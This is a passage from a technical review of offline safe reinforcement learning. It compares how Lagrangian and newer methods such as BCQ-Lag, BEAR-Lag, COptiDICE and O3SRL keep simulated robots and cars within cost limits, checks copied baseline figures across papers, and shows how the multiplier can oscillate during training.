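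The length of training may add to the effect. On the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates with 512 samples in each. CarRun's full dataset has at most about 130,000 recorded steps, so training uses each step roughly 400 times. With a tenth of the trajectories and the same number of updates, it would use each step about 4,000 times, and a network could more easily memorise chance patterns in the small sample.

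### Removing the most rewarding trajectories

The discarding filter deletes trajectories within a chosen range of cost and reward. Liu and colleagues used it to make two kinds of dataset. For a "tempting" dataset, they deleted the upper half by reward of the low-cost trajectories, so the remaining safe trajectories have low rewards while the risky ones still include high rewards. For a "low-reward" dataset, they made the same cut in the high-cost half.

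The tempting datasets usually led to high costs and high rewards on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. The low-reward datasets tended to bring costs down.

A small example shows what a Lagrange multiplier must do under each of the two cuts. The cost limit is 20, and a policy can copy either the best low-cost trajectory or the best high-cost one.

| Dataset | Best cheap trajectory | Best costly trajectory | λ needed to prefer the cheap one |
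|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Reward 60, cost 10 | Reward 90, cost 40 | Above 1 |
| Tempting | Reward 45, cost 10 | Reward 90, cost 40 | Above 1.5 |
| Low-reward | Reward 60, cost 10 | Reward 55, cost 40 | None |

A multiplier that worked as intended would keep rising until the policy met the limit. Training on the tempting dataset would then lower the policy's reward but leave its cost within the limit. If λ stopped at 1.2, the policy would be safe on the full dataset but unsafe on the tempting one. If λ stayed at zero, the policy would be safe only on the low-reward dataset. The trends on the Bullet tasks look more like the result of a penalty that is too weak, or too slow to adjust, than of one that works as intended.

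The low-reward cut is informative because on some tasks it removes no safe data. BallCircle's most costly trajectory has a cost of 80. If the two halves divide the range of costs, the filter deletes only trajectories with costs above 40, which is the loosest limit in that suite. Every trajectory that meets the limit remains, so BC-Safe would train on the same data as before. If another method's cost falls on such a task, the reason is that it has fewer rewarding violations to learn from, since the amount of safe behaviour it can copy hasn't changed.

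Liu and colleagues suggest that future methods could choose which parts of a dataset to learn from. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) takes up this idea. Its method puts safe, high-reward trajectories in one group and unsafe or unrewarding ones in another, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. It uses the classifier's scores to train a policy to produce the first kind of behaviour and avoid the second, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

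### Mislabelled trajectories

The noise filter changes the totals of 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories so that each appears to have a high reward and a cost within the limit. The altered records represent lucky episodes, such as a reckless trip on which the driver happened to meet no traffic.

Several methods got much worse, most clearly CPQ on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, where reward dropped substantially and cost rose. Liu and colleagues don't comment on BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag here. Their 2023 preprint contains two versions of the plot, and they note that the appendix version corrects the one in the main text.

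CPQ's all-or-nothing test may make it fragile. Suppose the limit is 40 and the true cost of an action is 42. CPQ should then give the action no credit for future reward. If a tenth of the examples carry a false cost of 20, the average becomes

0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 20 = 39.8

and the action passes the test with full credit. A Lagrangian penalty would shrink by only about 5%, from 42λ to 39.8λ. This could explain why CPQ's cost rose, but not why it also lost reward.

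Methods that select trajectories by their recorded cost have a different weakness, because they treat unsafe trajectories mislabelled as safe like any other safe ones. If 200 of a dataset's 1,000 trajectories are safe, relabelling 10% of the other 800 as safe adds 80 unsafe trajectories to the safe group, so about 29% of the trajectories BC-Safe imitates are unsafe. A cost critic should be less affected by the same corruption because it averages over good and bad labels. But it learns from single steps, and Liu and colleagues describe the change in cost only in terms of episode totals, so the size of the effect depends on how the filter spreads that change over the steps.

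### The OmniSafe test

The OmniSafe library's offline benchmark, *Offline Algorithms*, reports results on two SafetyGymnasium Circle tasks, PointCircle1 and CarCircle1, after one million training steps with a cost limit of 25. A parameter β sets the share of safe trajectories in each dataset.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) groups three of the four tested methods as Q-learning methods, but only two of those, BCQ-Lag and C-CRR, are Lagrangian. Lee and colleagues built C-CRR by adding a cost critic and a multiplier to CRR, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those its reward critic rates highly. The third, VAE-BC, is plain imitation with the kind of generative model that BCQ uses to propose actions, so it is a closer comparison for BCQ-Lag than BC-All is. The fourth method, COptiDICE, also has a multiplier.

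These are the average costs per episode, rounded to whole numbers:

| Task | β | VAE-BC | BCQ-Lag | C-CRR | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.25 | 110 | 113 | 127 | 67 |
| Point | 0.50 | 62 | 95 | 97 | 54 |
| Point | 0.75 | 41 | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Car | 0.25 | 151 | 125 | 123 | 91 |
| Car | 0.50 | 126 | 108 | 89 | 71 |
| Car | 0.75 | 86 | 78 | 48 | 49 |

All three methods with a constraint exceed the cost limit of 25 in every row. BCQ-Lag's costs are 3.1 to 5.0 times the limit, in line with its results on the same two tasks in DSRL (2.38 and 5.25).

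Costs fall as the share of safe data rises, except for COptiDICE on the point task. From β = 0.25 to β = 0.75, BCQ-Lag's cost drops by 25% on the point task and 38% on the car task, while C-CRR's drops by about 60% on both. The evidence for BCQ-Lag is weaker on the point task, where its cost falls by 28, from 113 to 85, but the reported spreads are as large as 33.

VAE-BC, which imitates the data, is a useful baseline for BCQ-Lag. On the car task, BCQ-Lag's cost was always lower than VAE-BC's, by at most 17%. On the point task with mostly safe data, BCQ-Lag's cost was twice VAE-BC's and its reward was 7% higher. A quarter of that dataset was unsafe, and BCQ-Lag apparently shifted towards the unsafe behaviour because it produced more reward.

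Lee and colleagues had already found the same dependence in 2022. They trained several methods, including C-CRR, on a simulated walking robot with datasets in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the trajectories met the constraint. Both reward and cost rose for every method as the share of high-cost trajectories grew. Adding the multiplier to CRR did not keep its cost within the limit. With 80% safe data, C-CRR had a lower cost than imitation on three of the robots, including the walking robot, but earned clearly less reward.

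Based on the benchmark results, OmniSafe's notes tell users to expect poor safety from data with many unsafe trajectories. They recommend an even mixture of data from two policies, one that gets high reward regardless of safety and one that is safe but gets slightly lower reward. Xu and colleagues used much the same mixture in 2021. This advice is hard to follow for someone who has only a fixed log of past behaviour.

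### Weak constraint or harder problem?

These results may mean that the policy inherits the costs of the behaviour it learns from and that the multiplier λ changes them only slightly. This is plausible for BCQ-Lag because λ does not affect which actions its generative model proposes.

A rival explanation is that having fewer safe trajectories makes the learning problem itself harder. A method then has fewer examples of how to earn reward within the cost limit, and its estimates for safe actions get worse. Costs could then rise even if the multiplier responded correctly to the critic's estimates.

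The rival reading predicts that a Lagrangian method should improve on imitation most when safe data are plentiful. The OmniSafe costs can be restated as differences from VAE-BC to check this:

| β | BCQ-Lag, car | C-CRR, car | BCQ-Lag, point | C-CRR, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −17% | −19% | +3% | +16% |
| 0.50 | −14% | −29% | +52% | +56% |
| 0.75 | −9% | −43% | +107% | +21% |

On the car task, C-CRR's advantage over imitation more than doubles when safe examples are more common, as predicted. On both tasks, BCQ-Lag instead compares worst with imitation where safe examples are most common, so a shortage of them can't be the main cause of its violations in that data.

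The small random problems of Lee and colleagues are also evidence against the rival reading, at least for simple cases. The policy that collected the data had an average cost of 0.09 in one version, just inside the limit of 0.1, and 0.11 in the other, just outside it. This small change made every baseline break the limit severely, including C-SPIBB, a Lagrangian version of a method that stays close to the collecting policy. COptiDICE generally met the limit on the same data, although it gave up reward when there were few trajectories. The data therefore contained enough information to find a safe policy, and the other methods failed to use it. C-SPIBB's failure may be due as much to the pull towards the collecting policy as to the multiplier.

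A cleaner test would separate the number of safe trajectories from their share, because β changes both. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, lowering β from 0.75 to 0.25 cuts the safe ones from 750 to 250 and triples the unsafe ones. The test could instead keep the same 250 safe trajectories and add either 83 unsafe ones (β = 0.75) or 750 (β = 0.25). BCQ-Lag's cost should be high in both cases if a shortage of safe examples causes the violations, but much lower with 83 unsafe trajectories if the cost depends on the safe share. The smaller dataset would, if anything, raise the cost, as in the thinning experiment, so a clearly lower cost would be strong evidence that the share matters.

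Running plain BCQ on the same datasets would then show how much of BCQ-Lag's behaviour is due to the multiplier. If the two methods' costs rose together and stayed close, the multiplier would be having very little effect. If BCQ-Lag were far safer than BCQ when safe data was plentiful but lost that advantage as safe data became scarce, that would support the rival reading. OmniSafe's example script includes plain BCQ among the methods to run, but the published results omit it.

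## Tighter cost limits and the retests of 2025 and 2026

The make-up of the data strongly affected the Lagrangian methods' costs. The cost limit should too, since the multiplier exists to make the policy respond to it. The main DSRL results average over three limits, so they can't show whether the limit has this effect, but several later papers tested the same methods at a single, tighter limit.

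### Why low limits are harder

Lowering the cost limit leaves fewer safe trajectories to learn from. Suppose a dataset has 100 trajectories with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. About 40 of them are safe at a limit of 40, but only about five are safe at a limit of 5, and the 95 or so unsafe ones probably include nearly all those with high rewards.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of fewer safe trajectories by training its method, B2R, on random fractions of them at a cost limit of 10. On BallCircle, the normalised cost was 0.59 with all the safe trajectories, 0.88 with 20% of them and 2.50 with 5%. Results on DroneCircle were similar, but those on a driving task were erratic, with a cost of 2.57 at 20% and 0.33 at 5%. B2R discards all unsafe trajectories before training, so its violations on the Circle tasks occurred without any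 unsafe trajectories in the training data.

BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe trajectories, has the same problem. It met the limit on six of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks in the DSRL results, but only on CarRun when Chemingui and colleagues tested it at a limit of 5, half the tightest DSRL limit for that suite.

A Lagrangian method also needs a higher multiplier at a lower limit. If the best reward a policy can earn at cost C is 10√C, for example, one more unit of cost adds about 5/√C reward, and the multiplier λ must equal this amount at the limit for the policy to stop there. λ should then be 0.79 at a limit of 40 but 2.24 at a limit of 5. A multiplier that rises slowly or has a low ceiling may therefore be high enough at 40 but much too low at 5.

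Errors in the cost critic also matter more under tighter limits. If the critic underestimates cost by 5, a policy whose estimated cost equals the limit has a true normalised cost of 1.125 at a limit of 40 and 2 at a limit of 5.

### Why a new limit needs a new training run

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the limit only during training, to update the multiplier λ. The trained policy doesn't take the limit as an input, so a user can't make it more cautious by lowering the limit. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that changing the limit after training destabilises the multiplier and can make the optimisation diverge. They conclude that each new limit requires full retraining.

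Sequence models such as CDT avoid this because the remaining cost allowance is one of their inputs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained a single B2R model for limits of 10, 20 and 40 and compared it with separate models for each limit on three tasks. Both the single model and the separate models met the limit in eight of the nine cases and failed in the same one.

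### Does the multiplier respond to the limit?

If a policy has the same raw cost at every limit, its score at a tighter limit is easy to predict from the DSRL average. For BulletSafetyGym, with limits of 10, 20 and 40, the score at a limit of 5 would be higher by a factor of

(1/5) / [(1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) / 3] ≈ 3.43

A method that responded fully to the limit would instead score about 1 or less at any limit.

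Chemingui and colleagues ran two Lagrangian methods on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks at a cost limit of 5, using the DSRL implementations. The table compares their scores for one of them, COptiDICE, with the DSRL averages.

| Task | Reward, DSRL | Reward, limit 5 | Cost, DSRL | Cost expected at limit 5 if raw cost is unchanged | Cost measured at limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.59 | 0.53 | 3.52 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
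| CarRun | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DroneRun | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4.15 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| AntRun | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.61 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| CarCircle | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.14 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| DroneCircle | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| AntCircle | 0.17 | 0.18 | 5.04 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

COptiDICE apparently learned almost the same policy whatever the cost limit was. Its rewards barely changed, and its costs are close to the predictions on every task. An average over three limits could hide some variation, but that variation is unlikely to cancel out on all eight tasks.

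BEAR-Lag's results are less regular. On BallRun, for instance, its reward rose from −0.47 in DSRL to 0.53 at a limit of 5, but its cost was 18.6 times the limit, which means that the robot was in violation for about 93 of the episode's 100 steps. Its averages changed less. Its average reward was 0.46, compared with 0.48 in DSRL, and its average cost was 14.5 times the limit, close to the 13.0 it would have been if the raw cost had not changed. It broke the limit on all eight tasks except AntRun, where it earned a reward of only 0.02.

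BCQ-Lag has been tested on some SafetyGymnasium tasks at a cost limit of 10, half the tightest DSRL limit for that suite. The conversion factor is again 3.43. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the velocity results below, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports the other three.

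| Task | Cost, DSRL | Cost expected at limit 10 if raw cost is unchanged | Cost reported at limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 18.21 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| HopperVelocity | 5.02 | 17.2 | 14.9 |
| AntVelocity | 4.15 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| CarButton1 | 1.63 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| CarButton2 | 2.13 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

BCQ-Lag's cost was clearly below the prediction on AntVelocity and CarButton2, so it may have responded to the limit there, but not enough to become safe. On CarGoal1, where it was safe in DSRL, its raw cost was probably about the same as before, and it now exceeded the limit. Some of BCQ-Lag's safe results in DSRL may therefore mean only that the limits were loose enough to allow the cost it would have incurred anyway.

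Loose cost limits can test for over-conservatism, since a policy that still earns nothing under them is either too cautious or unable to do the task. *GAS* (2026) reports separate results for limits at 70%, 80% and 90% of each task's maximum cost. On AntRun, two of the nine methods compared earned a reward below 0.1 at zero cost even with these limits, while two others earned about 0.85 without exceeding them.

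### New measurements and copied ones

Papers that propose a new method usually include a table comparing it with older methods, and many of the entries for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag come from earlier tables. For example, BCQ-Lag's DSRL result on CarCircle1, a reward of 0.73 and a cost of 5.25, reappears in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026).

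*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges taking some results from the benchmark, and an error in its table confirms that the BCQ-Lag results are among them. The table lists a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.47 for BCQ-Lag on DroneRun, whereas DSRL lists 0.72 and 5.54. But the table gives BCQ-Lag's average cost for the suite as 3.11, which is correct only with DSRL's 5.54. With 2.47, the average would be 2.73.

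*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* also appears to have a misplaced decimal point. It lists a cost of 10.5 for BC-All on PointButton1, but the DSRL average for BC-All is consistent only with a cost of about 1.05.

The table in Hu and colleagues is harder to interpret. They say they ran the baselines themselves, at a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks. But their results for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on the four Button tasks are identical to the DSRL averages for limits of 20, 40 and 80. On HalfCheetahVelocity and CarGoal1, BCQ-Lag's scores match those in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which suggests that both papers used an older source. BCQ-Lag also has the same pair of scores, 0.53 and 8.35, on both PointCircle2 and CarCircle2, although these tasks involve different robots.

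This is how the papers with a BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag baseline compare:

| Paper | Lagrangian baseline | Limit | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* | BCQ-Lag, 38 tasks | Three DSRL limits | Copied from DSRL |
| *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* | BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag | Three DSRL limits | Apparently copied from DSRL |
| *Latent Feasibility Guidance* | BCQ-Lag | 10 | Probably copied, at least in part |
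| Hu and colleagues | BCQ-Lag, 38 tasks | 10 | Mixed |
| Guo and colleagues | BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, 4 tasks | 10 | Apparently new |
| Chemingui and colleagues | BEAR-Lag, 8 tasks | 5 | New |

Kim and colleagues' retest of BEAR-Lag on all 38 tasks is also new. Other recent papers leave out both BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. *Beyond Hard Constraints* compares its method with four newer ones, and *Certified Safety Curation* retrains only CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE.

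Copying a baseline's published score is reasonable if the new method follows the same protocol, and it avoids the risk of running a rival method badly. But a score that appears in three papers may come from a single experiment, and any fault in that experiment then affects all three. On CarCircle1, BCQ-Lag's DSRL score of 5.25 corresponds to a raw cost of about 180 if the cost was the same at every limit. OmniSafe's tests on its own datasets gave 78 to 125, and the score in Hu and colleagues corresponds to about 111. All of these are far above the limit, but the size of the violation is much less certain than the repeated 5.25 makes it look.

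Two of the new measurements probably contain an error or use a different scale. Guo and colleagues report BEAR-Lag costs of 104 times the limit on HalfCheetahVelocity and 124 times on HopperVelocity. With their formula, these correspond to raw costs of at least 1,055 and 1,253 in episodes of 1,000 steps. The raw cost of such an episode cannot exceed 1,000 if each step above the speed limit costs 1, as is usual in these tasks.

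The BCQ-Lag results in Hu and colleagues that don't match earlier tables differ greatly from DSRL's. BCQ-Lag's average cost was 1.54 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.64 on MetaDrive. If its raw cost were unchanged, these averages would be 5.3 and 3.5. It met the limit on all nine driving tasks, but its reward was below 0.1 on six of them. On easy roads with sparse traffic, its reward was 0.09 and its cost 0.92, compared with 0.78 and 5.01 in DSRL. It did very well on medium roads with sparse traffic, with a reward of 0.92 and a cost of 0.42.

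Part of the improvement probably comes from how they chose which results to report. When a method had safe configurations, they reported the one with the highest reward, and otherwise they prioritised low cost. This favours safe results, and a user without a simulator could not make the same choice. Still, the driving results show that BCQ-Lag can fail in either direction on the same data. Its cost was five times the limit in one experiment, and it earned almost no reward in another.

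### A minimax method that meets a limit of 5

The method that Chemingui and colleagues proposed in October 2025, O3SRL, provides some evidence on whether the Lagrangian idea or its usual implementation is at fault. It solves the same kind of problem as BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, with a single multiplier:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over D of R(D) − λ (C(D) − κ)

D is a probability distribution over policies, so the solution may be a mixture of policies, like the coin toss between fast and slow driving. R(D) and C(D) are the average discounted reward and cost under D.

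O3SRL differs from BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag mainly in how it finds λ. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag estimate the policy's cost and move λ up or down by a small step. O3SRL repeatedly chooses λ from a short list, usually five values from 0 to 5, and learns which values to choose more often. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw a value of λ from the list, using the current probabilities.
2. Replace every reward in the dataset with r − λ (c − (1 − γ)κ), and train an ordinary offline method on it for 10 updates, continuing from the policy of the previous round.
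3. Take the offline method's estimate V of the policy's total under this modified reward, and lower the weight of the chosen λ by a factor of exp(−ηV / P(λ)), where P(λ) was its probability and η is 0.002.

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5, the modified reward adds 0.05λ for a step without cost and subtracts 0.95λ for a step that costs 1. Suppose a policy has a total reward of 30 and a cost of 25. Its modified total is 30 at λ = 0 and 30 − 5 × 20 = −70 at λ = 5. The update favours values of λ with low modified totals, so λ = 5 becomes more likely. If the cost falls to 1, the modified total is 30 at λ = 0 and 50 at λ = 5, so λ = 0 becomes more likely. Dividing by P(λ) compensates for values of λ that the algorithm rarely tries.

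This rule, called EXP3, is a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning that over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best single λ in hindsight. It also removes the need for a separate estimate of each policy's cost. In every round, CBPL, the older method that diverged in the 2021 comparison, calls an offline learner twice and an evaluation procedure four times, while O3SRL calls an offline learner once. O3SRL still relies on a learned value estimate because V comes from the offline method.

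Chemingui and colleagues prove that the solution is close to the minimax optimum. Their bound on the error is the sum of the offline learner's error, a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and a term for using a short list of multipliers. The bound is loose, since with five multipliers and γ = 0.99 the last term alone is 100/5 = 20, and the total reward is at most 90. The guarantee covers only the average of all the policies, but the experiments use the last one.

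#### The results

Their main experiment used TD3+BC as the offline learner. They trained it for 100,000 steps and tested three seeds for 20 episodes each, all at a cost limit of 5.

| Task | BEAR-Lag reward | BEAR-Lag cost | O3SRL reward | O3SRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.53 | 18.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.25 | 30.17 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | −0.21 | 14.85 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
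| BallCircle | 0.85 | 10.92 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.73 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.84 | 15.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.67 | 19.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

O3SRL was the only one of the nine methods tested that met the limit on all eight tasks. Its average reward was 0.51, slightly above BEAR-Lag's 0.46, and its average cost was about 1% of BEAR-Lag's. It also met a limit of 10 on six of seven SafetyGymnasium tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, O3SRL had a reward of 0.93 and no cost, while BCQ-Lag's cost in the tests by Guo and colleagues was about 64 times that limit.

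O3SRL's average cost on DroneRun was 0.68, which is under the limit, but one of its three seeds went well over. The standard deviation was 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that large is possible only if two seeds had a cost of about zero and the third had a cost of about 2.04, twice the limit. CDT did much better on this task, with a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.07.

#### Which parts matter?

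O3SRL's results depended heavily on its list of multipliers. When Chemingui and colleagues lowered the highest value from 5 to 2, O3SRL broke the limit on five of the eight tasks. Its costs on BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle were 7.20, 8.07 and 13.32, compared with 10.92, 7.39 and 15.40 for BEAR-Lag, so a minimax method with too weak a penalty can produce violations about as large as BEAR-Lag's. With a highest value of 10, O3SRL met the limit on all eight tasks but often got lower rewards, for example 0.37 instead of 0.49 on DroneCircle.

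The number of multipliers mattered much less. With only two, O3SRL met the limit on all six tasks tested, though its rewards were usually slightly lower. It also stayed within the limit on all four Circle tasks when TD3+BC was replaced with IQL, another offline method.

A fixed multiplier did almost as well on DroneCircle at a limit of 5:

| Multiplier | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (λ = 0) | 0.90 | 18.18 |
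| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Highest (λ = 5) | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Chosen during training | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The fourth value would have performed nearly as well as O3SRL, but finding it would have required tests in the simulator. O3SRL found a suitable trade-off without those tests, although someone still had to choose the range of multipliers.

O3SRL's response to the cost limit also depended largely on its list of multipliers rather than its learning rule. With evenly spaced multipliers, its reward on DroneCircle was 0.46, 0.46 and 0.45 at limits of 5, 20 and 40, with zero cost each time, so it was clearly over-conservative at the loosest limit. Chemingui and colleagues therefore designed a list whose middle values scale with (5/κ)^0.3, where κ is the limit, making them about half as large at a limit of 40 as at a limit of 5. With this list, the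 reward rose from 0.49 at the tightest limit to 0.65 at the loosest, where the cost was 0.85.

One seed produced the gain on BallRun at a limit of 40, where the average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.53 with the same change, at an average cost of 0.71. The spreads were 0.48 for reward and 1.24 for cost, so two seeds must have had a cost near zero and the third a cost of about 2.1. The rewards fit this pattern, with two seeds at about 0.25 and one at about 1.09. The extra reward came from a policy that broke the limit, not from better use of the allowance.

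These experiments are good evidence against blaming the Lagrangian form itself, because O3SRL uses one multiplier for the whole problem and met a strict limit on tasks where BEAR-Lag's cost was often more than ten times the limit. They don't show which part of BEAR-Lag's implementation is at fault, because O3SRL also uses a different offline learner and rule for λ, and has no separate cost critic. It also clips and rescales the rewards, which makes the same range of multipliers suitable for different tasks. Training TD3+BC on the same rescaled rewards, with an ordinary cost critic and a multiplier that moves in small steps, would show how much O3SRL's rule for λ contributes.

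### Other recent methods under the same limits

B2R, which doesn't use a multiplier, also did well at tight limits. At a limit of 5, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a reward of 0.60 and a cost of 0.98 on BallCircle, and a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.58 on DroneCircle. BEAR-Lag earned about 0.85 on both, but its costs were 11 and 15 times the limit. B2R gave up much less reward to stay safe on AntVelocity, where it had a reward of 0.97 and a cost of 0.99 at a limit of 10. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, BCQ-Lag's reward there was only 0.02 higher, and its cost was 8.4 times the limit.

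Guo and colleagues' method, DRCORL, replaces the multiplier with a switching rule. It improves only reward when the estimated cost is well below the limit and only lowers cost when the estimate is well above it. In between, it combines the two updates after removing the parts that conflict. To guard against underestimated costs, it trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average. DRCORL met a limit of 10 on all four velocity tasks, with rewards of 0.68 to 0.88. BCQ-Lag met the limit only on Walker2dVelocity, but its reward there was higher than DRCORL's, at 0.80 compared with 0.74. The comparison may also overstate DRCORL's advantage, since CDT did far worse on HalfCheetahVelocity than it did in DSRL, and Guo and colleagues say they did not tune CDT.

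Constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) gives its policy and critics the cost limit as an input, so it can adapt to a new limit without retraining. Chemingui and colleagues found CCAC safe on four of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks at a limit of 5, compared with one for BEAR-Lag. Its failures were as bad as BEAR-Lag's, with costs of 24.57 on CarRun and 16.29 on DroneRun. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, CCAC's cost on CarCircle1 was 5.13, almost the same as BCQ-Lag's 5.25 in DSRL, but its reward was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for BCQ-Lag.

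## Oscillation of the multiplier during training

The theoretical guarantee for O3SRL covers the average of the policies from all its rounds, but Chemingui and colleagues tested the policy from the last round. In Lagrangian training the two can differ greatly, because the policy and the multiplier λ may oscillate instead of converging.

### An example with one decision

Suppose a policy makes one decision per episode and takes a risky action with probability p. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has neither, so the expected reward and the expected cost are both p. With a cost limit of 0.3, the Lagrangian is

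p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ

The best policy within the limit has p = 0.3, and the matching multiplier is λ = 1, where the penalty cancels the reward for the risky action. But at λ = 1 every value of p is equally good, so nothing moves the policy towards 0.3. The best choice is p = 1 when λ is lower and p = 0 when it is higher.

Now let the policy always use the best p for the current λ (and p = 1 in a tie), with a step size of 0.1. λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 when p = 1 and falls by 0.03 when p = 0. Starting from zero, it passes 1 after 15 updates, and from then on it repeats the same ten values:

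| λ | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over training, the policy takes the risky action 30% of the time, which is the correct rate, but no single policy during training has p = 0.3. If training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a 30% chance that the final policy's cost is 3.3 times the limit and a 70% chance that it earns nothing.

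Throughout the cycle, λ stays within 7% of its correct value. A smaller step size would keep it closer, but p would still jump between 0 and 1. A nearly flat λ curve therefore doesn't prove that the policy has settled.

A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the problem remains. Suppose p moves by 0.1 × (1 − λ) at each update, and λ then moves by 0.1 × (p − 0.3). If p starts at 0.5 and λ at 1, p swings between about 0.1 and 0.5 in a cycle of about 63 updates, and the swings neither grow nor die out. The policy passes through 0.3 twice in each cycle but never stays there.

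### The average policy and the final policy

The average comes out right because λ keeps a running account of the excess cost. In the ten-step example, λ never has to be held at zero, so its total change over T updates is 0.1 times the sum of all the excess costs. Dividing by 0.1 × T gives

average excess cost = (λ at the end − λ at the start) / (0.1 × T)

Since λ never goes above 1.07, the average p is within about 0.011 of 0.3 after 1,000 updates. The same argument works whenever λ stays bounded, even if it doesn't converge.

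To use the average policy, a user would save the policies from training, pick one at random before each episode and follow it for the whole episode. The expected reward and cost are then the averages of the saved policies' expected rewards and costs. Averaging the policies' *actions* instead can be dangerous, because if one policy steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the average action drives straight into it. Averaging the networks' weights does not guarantee the average reward and cost either.

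Researchers usually keep only the last policy because storing thousands is awkward, and DSRL tests only that one. In the ten-step example, suppose a benchmark trains three seeds that stop at unrelated points in the cycle. There is a 34% chance that all three end at p = 0, which would look like extreme caution. Otherwise at least one ends at p = 1, and the average normalised cost is 1.11, 2.22 or 3.33. The same method, with perfect cost estimates, could therefore look over-conservative in one experiment and unsafe in another.

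On DroneRun, one O3SRL seed had about twice the allowed cost and the other two had almost none, which fits this pattern. Ordinary differences between seeds could also produce this result, and only testing earlier policies from each run would distinguish the two explanations.

### The PID controller in OSRL

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats updating the multiplier λ as a control problem. The usual update is "integral" control because λ depends on the accumulated excess cost. λ therefore takes time to build up when the policy becomes unsafe, and it is still high when the policy becomes safe again. Stooke and colleagues found that the resulting oscillation and overshoot led to constraint violations during online training. They added proportional and derivative terms to damp the oscillation, which gives a PID controller.

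OSRL uses this kind of controller for both BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, and Liu and colleagues say that it follows the implementation in their online library, FSRL. At each update, FSRL computes the excess cost e, which is the average of the estimated cost minus the limit, and sets

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × E + K_D × d)

where E is the running total of e, and d is the increase in e since the previous update. The code stops E and d from going below zero. In OSRL the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.003 and K_D = 0.001.

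The proportional term, K_P × e, reacts to the current excess, e. With K_P = 0.1, if the estimated cost is 10 above the limit, the term immediately adds 1 to λ, and the addition disappears as soon as the excess does.

The integral term, K_I × E, responds to the accumulated excess. A constant excess of 10 adds 0.03 at every update, so the integral term exceeds the proportional term after about 33 updates and reaches 3 after 100. It is the only term that can keep λ above zero when the estimated cost is exactly at the limit. The floor on E stops a large negative total from building up during a long safe period and delaying the response to a later violation.

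The derivative term, K_D × d, reacts to a rising cost before much excess has accumulated. OSRL's gain is so small that a sudden jump of 10 in the cost adds only 0.01 to λ. FSRL's default derivative gain is 0.1, a hundred times as large.

Suppose the excess has been 10 for 100 updates, so that λ is about 4, and the estimated cost then drops to 5 below the limit. The proportional term changes from 1 to −0.5, which immediately lowers λ to about 2.5. The integral term falls by only 0.015 per update and takes 200 updates to return to zero. Under integral control alone, λ would not have dropped immediately.

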